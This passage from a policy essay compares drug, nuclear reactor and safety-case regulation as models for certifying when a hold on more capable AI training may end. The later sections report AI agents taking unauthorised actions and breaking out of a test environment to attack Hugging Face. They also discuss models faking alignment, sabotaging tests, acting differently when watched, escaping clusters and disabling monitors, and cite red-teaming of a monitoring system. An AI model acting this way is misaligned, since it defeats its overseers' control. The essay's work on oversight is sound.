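To estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the new law, Peltzman built a model in which companies develop more drugs when the market is growing, and fitted it to the years before the law. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire shortfall to the law. He estimated that the net harm to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. In Seidman's summary, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million because they had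 fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because of weaker competition.

These sums leave out safety. Peltzman treated safety separately and more tentatively, and suggested that people would probably be better off accepting a higher chance of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster medical advances.

The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's criteria were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list did show a significant change. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas also doubt that only unimportant drugs disappeared, because most academic lists of major advances show a decline too.

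However, Grabowski and colleagues have a stronger objection to Peltzman's method. His model includes only the demand for drugs, and he attributes whatever it can't explain to the law. Researchers might have already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and better safety science made testing more expensive. His figure probably includes some of each of these effects.

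Comparing the United States with Britain helps to separate these causes, because British companies faced the same science and the same scandal under looser rules. Peltzman reports that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This is good evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but not that it caused the whole decline.

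It is harder to say how much patients lost. At a hostile Senate hearing in 1973, the subcommittee's chairman repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Britons had and Americans didn't. Peltzman mentioned practolol, a heart drug that later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delay that Peltzman was criticising had protected American patients from this harm.

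The FDA also has incentives to delay. Journalists can interview people injured by a bad drug, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died because a drug was still awaiting approval. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals but, as far as the FDA could find, none to investigate a failure to approve a drug. With these incentives, a single cautious official can do a lot of harm. FDA staff told Seidman that one person who distrusted drug companies had the power to block heart drugs, and that the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

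An AI certifier would face a different mix of pressures from a drug regulator. Needless delay would again have few identifiable victims, but the developers losing money from it would be some of the richest companies in the world. The certifier also couldn't count on learning caution from a scandal, as the FDA did from thalidomide, if the first serious mistake left no chance to recover.

### How often should a useless drug pass?

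Drug trials are customarily designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) ask which percentage would do patients the least harm overall. Like the lifting rule for capability holds, their method weighs the loss from each kind of mistake, in this case approving a useless drug or rejecting an effective one.

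Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version of the paper. They assume that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless and have side effects. They measure harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient, a figure they take from national statistics on injuries from medical treatment. If a drug that works is rejected, the harm to each patient equals the severity of the disease. They also count the harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial, and the delay to everyone else when a trial is larger. They then find the trial size and pass mark that minimize expected harm.

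| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version puts the optimal threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the customary 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient for milder ones.

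The 28% rate follows from the assumptions, although it seems reckless. Under them, missing a drug that works against pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the regulator should approve a drug unless it is at least 91% sure that the drug is useless.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of even odds that a drug works. If only one in ten of the drugs reaching this kind of trial worked, the same formula would give about 4% for pancreatic cancer instead of 28%. Grabowski and colleagues report that in the 1970s fewer than one in ten compounds entering human trials became products, but many of those failed early, so the odds at a final trial would have been better. The calculation also treats each trial in isolation, whereas the FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing each would pass both about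 once in 1,600 attempts.

The FDA has started to deal with starting odds more openly and has drafted guidance for trials that use them. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a comment on that guidance, supports the FDA's description of these odds as information from before the study rather than subjective belief. That description works for drugs because companies have tested thousands of them and recorded how many succeeded, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than today's.

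The percentages in the table don't carry over to AI either. They are high because the model limits the harm from a wrong approval to 0.07 per patient, far less than the harm if wrongly lifting an AI hold killed everyone. But the percentages vary between diseases, which is a reason not to set a single standard for all capability holds.

### Drugs and AI training runs

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. Under approval regulation, a company must carry out a minimum amount of testing, and the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. They think a simple version would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread from one place to another, and many companies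 take part in building and using a system. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could make approval more workable.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, is more favourable. It recommends seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI, but it also lists groundwork that governments should pursue before they apply it. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals show that a regulator can judge AI software made for a stated medical use. They are much weaker evidence that a regulator can judge a general system that might both write software and plan laboratory experiments.

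A regulator has to define a product to establish what its approval covers. The pill in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the pill in the trial. An AI developer, however, may keep training a model after its release, and customers can connect it to tools that nobody tested it with. A regulator could require a new application after every change, but it would then have to decide which changes were too small to count.

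Sampling also works less well for AI models than for drugs. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, doctors can be fairly sure that such reactions are rare, because one patient's reaction doesn't affect another's. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so they could all fail in the same way at the same time. A model might also behave better because it is being tested, which a pill can't do.

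The most important difference is that an AI system can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, before anyone applies to release it. Approval before sale works for drugs because a drug does no harm while it sits in a warehouse. Anthropic's models took their unauthorised actions in 2026 during security tests. Requiring approval only for the release of AI systems would therefore repeat the weakness of the 1938 law, under which thousands of people were already taking thalidomide while regulators reviewed it for sale.

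This makes the FDA's control of trials a better model for AI than its control of sales. Some of the FDA's reasons for stopping a trial apply directly to AI. For example, the FDA can stop a trial if the sponsor plans to give all the participants a drug with a high risk of sudden, unpredictable reactions at once, when it could have staggered the doses. A developer could likewise increase a model's capability in small steps and test it after each one.

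But the 30-day default for starting a trial would be dangerous to copy. It is tolerable for drugs because the first participants are few and have agreed to take part, and because halting the trial usually limits the harm to them. An AI regulator that ran out of time might let a developer build a system that couldn't be contained afterwards. AI is closer to a nuclear reactor, which can endanger people who never agreed to the risk as soon as it starts up. For systems above the set level, the developer should therefore have to wait for the regulator's approval, even to begin.

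## How does nuclear regulation decide when a reactor may start or restart?

An American company that has built a nuclear reactor can't load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) permits it. If the NRC does nothing, the reactor stays off. The NRC can also shut down a working reactor and decide when it may run again. Some of these shutdowns lasted years, so they show how a regulator certifies that a hold can end while the owner is losing money and the neighbours are frightened.

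### Who has to prove what

Under the NRC's *Burden of proof*, "the applicant or the proponent of an order" bears the burden unless the official in charge of a hearing orders otherwise. A company that wants a licence must therefore prove its case. If the NRC's staff want to suspend a licence the company already has, the burden is on the staff because they are proposing an order.

The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the current legal position, so the wording of a capability hold could decide who carries it. If a law banned all training above the set level and let developers apply for permission, the developers would carry the burden as applicants. If it left training legal but let a regulator order a halt, the regulator would carry the burden in a hearing on that order, even though both laws might cover the same systems.

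For hearings on the storage of used fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof* (2010) puts the burden of proof on the applicant and calls it the "risk of non-persuasion". Anyone who requests such a hearing must first show why it should be held.

The company must show "reasonable assurance" that the reactor will give the public adequate protection. In a dispute over the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, the NRC said in 2009 that this standard depends on technical judgement and compliance with the rules, not on 95% confidence or any other fixed level. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC can't consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but can when it decides whether to require more. In the lifting rule's terms, the NRC must set the minimum without counting D, the loss from keeping a safe reactor off.

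The NRC's staff, who are mostly engineers and inspectors, review applications and examine plants. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that Congress made independent of the staff, reviews the safety of proposed reactors and publishes its advice, which the NRC doesn't have to take. If someone with a stake in the outcome raises a valid objection, a licensing board hears the dispute. The board usually has one lawyer and two technical experts, and the staff appear before it as one of the parties. The Commission has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and can overrule both the staff and the boards.

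### Vogtle 3 and its 398 criteria

American companies used to need one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so a company could finish a plant and then be refused the licence on safety grounds. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence under rules called Part 52. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must perform and the acceptance criteria the results must meet. NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022) explains that, by law, these criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence and the law require.

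Vogtle 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to start up this way. Its builder, Southern Nuclear, applied to the NRC in March 2008 and received its license, *Vogtle, Unit 3 Combined License No. NPF-91*, in February 2012. The Commission voted 4–1 to issue it. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted no because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would apply the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima disaster before it started. A month after issuing the license, the NRC ordered safety improvements at Vogtle and other plants, so fixing the criteria in advance didn't stop it from adding requirements when it learned something new.

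The company could also ask the NRC to change the criteria, and in 2017 it asked to consolidate them. The NRC later agreed to drop some that duplicated other checks. By August 2020 the licence contained 399 criteria. The NRC's staff had verified 142 of these, were reviewing three and had not yet received the company's notices for the other 254 (Nieh, 2020, *Status of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria Closure*).

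For each criterion, the company performed the tests and sent a notice explaining why the result was good enough. NRC staff reviewed every notice but inspected only a sample of the underlying work. If the company later changed something that undermined an earlier result, it had to tell the NRC and resolve the problem. It did so, for example, after raising the floors of the turbine building by three feet.

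The last notices went in on 29 July 2022, bringing the total to 398, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). By then the NRC had little left to decide. It made its finding five days later, on 3 August, which allowed the company to load fuel. More than 14 years had passed since the application. The NRC took nearly four of them to issue the licence. Construction took most of the rest, running years late and far over budget, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during it. The NRC gave permission for a neighbouring reactor, Vogtle 4, in July 2023 and said that its experience with Unit 3 had helped (NRC, 2023).

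The Commission's staff made this finding without a vote by the commissioners, although it is often called the Commission's finding. The Commission had delegated it to the staff in 2013, and the head of the reactor office told the commissioners on 1 August 2022 that the staff were about to make it. Delegating it was reasonable because the Commission had already made the difficult judgement about what to put on the list. If the exit conditions for a capability hold were as specific as these, a legislature could probably leave the certification to technical staff too, but with a condition as vague as "an established consensus", it would be leaving them the whole decision.

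The finding is also narrow. Veil (2022) notes in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* that the finding doesn't verify that the company is complying with the plant's technical specifications and other licence conditions, which are separate requirements.

### Objecting to Vogtle 3

Outsiders can ask for a hearing before the reactor starts, but eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* requires them to make an initial case that the plant has failed or will fail one of the criteria, and that the failure would endanger the public. Even if the NRC grants a hearing, it can let the reactor run in the meantime if it has reasonable assurance that this is safe.

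The campaign group Nuclear Watch South tried in April 2020, without a lawyer. It argued that the company had given too little detail about how it would check the reactor's concrete walls and shield building. The Commission refused in NRC's *Memorandum and Order CLI-20-06* (2020), partly because the group hadn't identified which part of the company's notice was incomplete or what would go wrong at the plant as a result. The group also hadn't asked the company for the missing information first. When the group complained that the company wasn't using certain tests on the concrete, the Commission replied that the group was challenging the approved criteria themselves and should have done so earlier.

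The group complained that test reports were also missing, but companies don't have to send these to the NRC. They keep them at the site for inspectors to read. So an objector had to give specific evidence of a failure when much of the evidence was in the company's files.

This would be a serious weakness in AI regulation. Regulators would write the criteria before anyone had seen the AI system, so outsiders would have little to object to. By the time the results arrived, it would be too late to challenge the criteria. A rule could let objectors reopen a criterion if new research showed that a system might pass it and still be dangerous. Developers would have less certainty, but criteria for AI are much more likely to need correcting than criteria for a reactor's concrete.

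### Three Mile Island Unit 1

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had two reactors. Unit 1 was off for refuelling in March 1979 when the core of Unit 2 partly melted. Unit 1 was undamaged, but in July the NRC ordered it to stay shut down. This account of the next six years draws mostly on Stapleton's (1985) court judgment in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* and the NRC's decision to end the shutdown.

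A company can normally contest an order before it takes effect. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order CLI-85-09* (1985), the Commission recalls that it made the Unit 1 order effective immediately because it lacked reasonable assurance that the reactor could run safely. As with a clinical hold on a drug trial, the Commission did not have to show that the reactor was dangerous.

In August 1979 the Commission set out how the shutdown would end. The staff had proposed short-term improvements, such as retraining and re-examining every operator, and long-term ones. A licensing board would hold hearings on whether these were necessary and sufficient. The company would have to finish the short-term work and make reasonable progress on the rest. The head of the reactor staff would then certify that the company had met these conditions, and the Commission would decide whether to lift the shutdown order.

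The Commission expected the board to hold 60 days of hearings and decide within eleven months. The board held 155 days of hearings and still hadn't finished six years later. The record grew to more than 100,000 pages.

Much of the delay came from the condition that the company's management be competent to run the reactor. In 1981, shortly before the board's first decision, the staff reported that two senior operators might have cheated on their licensing exams. A former operator alleged that workers at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests before the accident. Then the owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and documents from the trial led NRC investigators to discover that the company had given inaccurate and incomplete answers to an official notice about the accident. Metropolitan Edison, which had run the plant at the time, pleaded guilty in February 1984 to a criminal charge of falsifying leak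 data.

By then a sister company, GPU Nuclear, had taken over. Eight of its twelve senior officers had joined the group after the accident, and it had 55 training staff, compared with Metropolitan Edison's seven. The NRC's staff concluded that they would probably have failed Metropolitan Edison if they had known about its conduct in time, but could accept GPU Nuclear. An appeal board wanted more hearings on the leak tests. The Commission overruled it in February 1985, reasoning that the people involved no longer ran the reactor.

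On 9 May 1985 the staff certified that the company had met all 155 conditions from the proceedings. On 29 May the Commission voted to lift the order. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the vote was 4–1, and that Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had asked for a delay. Two disputes about management were still open, but the Commission found that neither raised a serious doubt about safety. Because the law obliges the NRC to lift an emergency shutdown once it has resolved the concerns that led to it, the Commission let the reactor run while the disputes continued.

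Opponents went to court at once. The federal appeals court kept the plant shut while it considered the case, then ruled for the NRC in August. It reviewed only whether the decision was arbitrary, capricious or illegal, so it did not decide for itself whether the reactor was safe. The full court refused to rehear the case by 10 votes to 2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd*. On 2 October the U.S. Supreme Court refused to keep the plant closed any longer (*Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1985), and the reactor started up that month.

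In an earlier case, residents argued that the NRC should consider the psychological harm that a restart would do to people living nearby. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court, in a 1983 opinion by Justice Rehnquist, held that environmental law did not require the NRC to consider distress caused by the risk of an accident.

The reactor had no major accident after it restarted in 1985, and it ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. That record doesn't show that the six-year shutdown was a mistaken continuation, because the reactor had different managers and staff with far more training in 1985 than in 1979. A restart in 1980 would have left it with a company that had committed a crime over its safety data, and nobody can say how that would have turned out. The present owner, Constellation Energy, now wants to start the reactor again, and the plan was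 close to NRC approval in June 2026 (Acharya, 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*).

The NRC had planned to judge the company's competence from its organisation charts, staffing and record, but evidence from a former employee, an exam scandal and a commercial lawsuit changed its assessment. A body that certified an AI developer would likewise need a way to hear from people whom the developer didn't choose as witnesses.

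### Davis-Besse

The NRC used a quicker method at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that the owner, FirstEnergy, could look for cracks like those found at similar reactors. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers repairing the cracks found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

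The NRC's internal inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. He also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. The official test allowed a shutdown whenever the NRC lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe, so in practice the staff had reversed the burden of proof without any change in the rules.

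The NRC then set up a panel of its managers and inspectors to oversee the shutdown. The panel drew up a checklist of what FirstEnergy had to fix before a restart, including its equipment, its programmes for finding faults, and a culture of putting production ahead of safety. It held regular public meetings near the plant. In March 2004 it recommended a restart, and the head of the NRC's regional office approved it. The NRC also ordered FirstEnergy to pay for yearly independent assessments for the next five years, and the panel stayed in place after the restart.

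The shutdown lasted two years, a third as long as Three Mile Island's. The panel could move faster because it held no trial-like hearings, in which opponents could have cross-examined witnesses. But those opponents had to rely on the NRC, which had just misjudged the same plant. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees had made to the NRC in 2001.

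### Japan and local consent

Before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control, a failure known as regulatory capture. For example, regulators had told power companies that they needn't plan for a long loss of all electrical power, the kind of loss that led to the Fukushima meltdowns, and had then asked the companies to write the justification.

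The companies had formally been under supervision the whole time. But a burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence fails to persuade the judge, so it has little effect if the judge wants to be persuaded.

Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, outside the ministry, and brought in stricter rules in 2013. Every existing reactor had to pass a new review before it could run again. By early 2026, only fifteen of the 54 reactors that existed before the disaster had restarted. In 2024 the authority rejected a reactor, Tsuruga 2, for the first time. The rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active geological fault. The owner could not show that a fault beneath the reactor was inactive, and the authority did not have to prove that the fault would move.

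In Japan, a reactor that has passed the review still needs, in practice, the governor's consent to restart. Power companies have signed safety agreements with the prefectures and towns that host their plants, and by custom they wait for that consent. No law clearly gives governors a veto, but the custom holds because neither the companies nor the national government wants to run a reactor against open local opposition.

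Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, the largest nuclear plant in the world, shows how much this adds. It belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima. The regulator approved the design of its two newest reactors, Units 6 and 7, in 2017. In 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures, including a worker who entered the control room with a colleague's identity card. It lifted the ban in December 2023. The governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, withheld his consent for almost two more years while the prefecture examined evacuation plans and asked residents what they thought.

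Niigata's governor agreed to the restart in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him in December. In a survey by the prefecture, about 60% of residents had said that the conditions for a restart were not in place. TEPCO had promised Niigata 100 billion yen over ten years. The company restarted Unit 6 in January 2026, nearly 14 years after shutting it down. It stopped the reactor within days because of an alarm in the control-rod system, then started it again in February.

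A governor's consent is a second certification with no stated conditions for granting it. Nobody could tell TEPCO what would satisfy Governor Hanazumi, or whether the money had helped. But he could consider things the regulator couldn't, such as whether residents could evacuate on snowbound roads and whether they trusted TEPCO. Residents understandably wanted a say, because Niigata carries the risk while most of the electricity goes to the Tokyo region.

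### Britain's safety cases

American and Japanese regulators write detailed requirements, and a company shows that it has met them. In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site must make its own argument, called a safety case, that its plans are safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tests that argument. The site licence contains 36 standard conditions, several of which let ONR require the company to get its permission before steps such as pouring the first concrete, loading fuel or restarting after a long inspection.

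British law requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If ONR prosecutes a company for failing to do so, the company has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

Hunterston B in Scotland shows how a restart works. In 2018 an inspection of Reactor 3 found more cracks in its graphite core than the existing safety case allowed for. The operator, EDF, kept the reactor off and wrote a new safety case, arguing that the reactor could still shut down safely in an earthquake with more cracks than the old limit. The regulator, ONR, took until August 2020 to agree, and permitted only about six months of operation. EDF had to inspect the core again before running the reactor any longer, and in spring 2021 ONR allowed a final period of about six months.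 EDF closed the reactor for good that November.

This approach suits unfamiliar technology, because the regulator doesn't have to foresee every danger and write a rule about it. The permission is also limited, so a mistake has less time to do harm. But ONR needs more expertise than a regulator with a checklist, because its staff must find flaws in arguments written by people who know the reactor better than they do.

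### Can such rules stop an industry?

The obvious criticism of all these systems is that they make it easier to refuse permission than to grant it. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which blames the NRC for much of the decline of American nuclear power. It states that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, but that only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Those two are Vogtle 3 and 4.

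The comparison is partly fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Many of these cancellations had other causes, including high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. Cheap natural gas later made new reactors harder to justify. Vogtle's delays came largely from building an unfamiliar design with an inexperienced workforce. New safety rules did raise costs, especially when they arrived during construction and forced companies to redo work, but it is hard to say how much of the decline they explain.

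If they explain even a modest part, the harm was large. Utilities that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal and gas instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents. A regulator that counts only deaths from reactors leaves out the deaths from coal. Congress tried to correct this in 2024 by telling the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it regulates without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy.

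The executive order goes further and requires the NRC to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, less than half the time that Vogtle's licence took. Decisions on extending an existing reactor's life are due within a year. The NRC must also reduce the work of its advisory committee on reactor safeguards to the legal minimum. If the NRC misses a deadline, it loses some of the fees that it charges the applicant. The application is not approved automatically, so the reactor still stays off by default.

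That is a better way to hurry a regulator than the 1938 drug law, under which a drug was approved automatically if the regulator didn't respond. But a regulator with too little time can still approve something it doesn't understand. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had chaired the agency when Vogtle 3 received its permission. A commissioner who fears being dismissed has a reason to approve, whichever side formally has the burden of proof.

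### Reactors and AI systems

Vogtle's criteria worked because engineers had analysed the design beforehand. They could calculate that walls of a certain strength would survive an earthquake, so the inspectors only had to check that the company had built those walls. AI developers instead choose the data and the training method, then find out what the model does. A certifier could check that a developer had followed its training plan exactly and still know little about whether the model was safe.

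Engineers also understand how reactors fail. Fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and melts if cooling stops for too long, so the regulator knows to ask about pumps, power supplies and valves. The industry can check its calculations against about 20,000 reactor-years of experience. In that time, three major accidents have melted the cores of five power reactors, a crude rate of roughly one core per 4,000 reactor-years. Future AI systems have no such record. Nuclear engineers know what "reasonable assurance" means because of this experience, but if an AI law used the same words, their meaning would depend almost entirely on whoever applied them.

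The conditions about people would transfer to AI more easily. Metropolitan Edison and FirstEnergy both gave the NRC false information about safety, and an AI company under pressure to release a model could do the same. A regulator doesn't need a theory of alignment to ask whether a company's staff can report problems without losing their jobs, or to require new managers and outside assessors before it lifts a hold. However, good management can't compensate for the lack of a reliable test, because honest and competent people may still build a dangerous system without knowing it.

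A long delay also affects a reactor and an AI system differently. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was about as useful after six years of waiting as before, and other power stations supplied the electricity meanwhile. An AI developer held back for six years while its rivals continued would probably have nothing left worth approving. If the hold covered everyone, no developer would fall behind, but better algorithms and cheaper computing would make it easier to break the hold in secret. The NRC could let the hearings run on in 1981 without worrying that someone would secretly build a copy of Unit 1.

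## What evidence could show that a more capable AI system is safe to build?

Nobody can yet write acceptance criteria like Vogtle 3's for an AI system. Many proposals therefore follow Britain's nuclear regulator in requiring the developer to make a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) helped bring the idea from older industries to AI.

### The parts of a safety case

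Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope states which system the case covers and how people may use it. The evidence includes test results and expert reports. The argument explains why this evidence shows the system meets the objective. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them, so the developer bears the burden of proof.

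A safety case needs an argument as well as test results. For example, a model's failure on 200 hacking tests is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass and nobody can make it much better at hacking by giving it new tools. The safety case has to state such assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

The simplest argument that a system is safe is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But a capability hold mostly blocks systems that may be capable enough, so their developers would have to argue that safeguards will contain the system or that it won't try to do harm. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of such arguments for models that might be able to sabotage their own safety tests. One sketch relies on monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of deception or harmful plans. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the three fully succeeds.

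OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

### A safety case for the next training run

Suppose a developer wants to start a larger reinforcement learning run than any before it. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones. The safety case below is invented but uses similar kinds of evidence.

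The developer claims that the run has less than a 1% chance of letting a dangerous system escape. The claim covers one model, up to a stated amount of computing, on a cluster with no internet connection. It rests on three layers of protection:

- The model probably won't try to escape. The evidence is how smaller models behaved when they had the chance.
- If it tries, the cluster will probably hold it. The evidence is several weeks of attempts by security staff and other models to break out.
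- If it gets out of the cluster, monitors will probably alert staff in time to stop it. The evidence is a series of drills in which staff faked an escape and timed the response.

If each of the three layers has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in 1,000, so the claim holds by a wide margin.

The reviewers' main job is to look for defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail even if all the evidence were accurate. For example, a larger run might produce tendencies that the smaller models didn't have. The drills may show that staff can stop a run within 30 minutes, but a capable model might need only ten. Or a model skilled enough to leave the cluster might also be skilled enough to disable the monitors. In that case the third layer adds nothing and the risk rises to 1 in 100, so the developer can no longer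 claim it is below 1%.

The second and third layers have real defeaters. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolated environments alone to contain highly capable models. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

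A defeater needn't end the application. The developer could repair the fault, or narrow the claim by asking to run only the first tenth of the training and then test the model again. A certifier should also ask the developer to write down, before the tests, which results would make it withdraw the claim, because otherwise the developer can explain away almost any result later.

### Paper safety

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the Nimrod type with a Ministry of Defence team, and the company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers.

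Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, blamed a culture of "paper safety". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the system that produced the document, including obscure language, audits that checked only whether people had followed the process, and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. Nimrods had flown for decades, so the people who wrote the document thought they were recording what everyone already knew.

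Redwood Research fears that people arguing for a model's safety won't look for danger. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees this as a general weakness of safety cases, which she has criticised in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that nobody may be able to write a safety case free of this bias.

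Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only once a system is finished. The dispute is hard to settle with data. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

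Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", but Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. A new name probably wouldn't have made anyone look harder for faults in the Nimrod. It would help more to pay a separate team to write the strongest argument that the system is unsafe, and to give the certifier that argument along with the safety case. The team would need enough time and access to find faults, because the Nimrod was lost despite having an independent adviser.

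### Safe to release or safe to build?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a more specific criticism of the safety cases AI researchers have proposed. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired, whereas AI safety cases mostly cover the decision to release a finished model. The premise that Habli and his earlier co-authors had called false for other industries is therefore largely true for AI.

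Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not merely because test flights didn't crash. An AI developer that argues for safety only from tests of the finished model is in effect claiming that it looked for problems and didn't find any. They also criticise a published template that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with test results, without arguing why those results are enough.

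Their example starts from the claim that a system won't lead to a catastrophe. It breaks this claim down by danger, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned, and lists controls for each during development, at release and afterwards. This is clearly better for a capability hold than a case about release alone, because a hold has to cover training. Buhl and colleagues also thought that safety cases could inform the decision to start a training run, although they used release as their main example.

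But starting earlier helps only if developers know which early decisions make a system safer. Aircraft engineers have learned this from a century of accidents. The example is also meant to show that the developer has controlled each danger "as thoroughly as possible". But a developer could do everything possible and still have a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe. That developer would have to wait under the lifting rule, which ends a hold only when the probability of danger is low enough.

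Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which dangers a safety case must cover. If the developer chooses them, a reviewer may approve a flawless argument about the wrong danger. The certifier should therefore set the list of dangers, or at least be able to add to it.

### How much can clean tests prove?

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

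The developer in the burden-of-proof example needed a likelihood ratio of about 25, and 30,000 clean trials would fall slightly short of that. If a safe system never fails and an unsafe one fails on average once in 10,000 trials, the safe system will always complete 30,000 trials without a failure, and the unsafe one will do so 5% of the time. That gives a ratio of 20. Reaching 25 would take a little over 32,000 clean trials.

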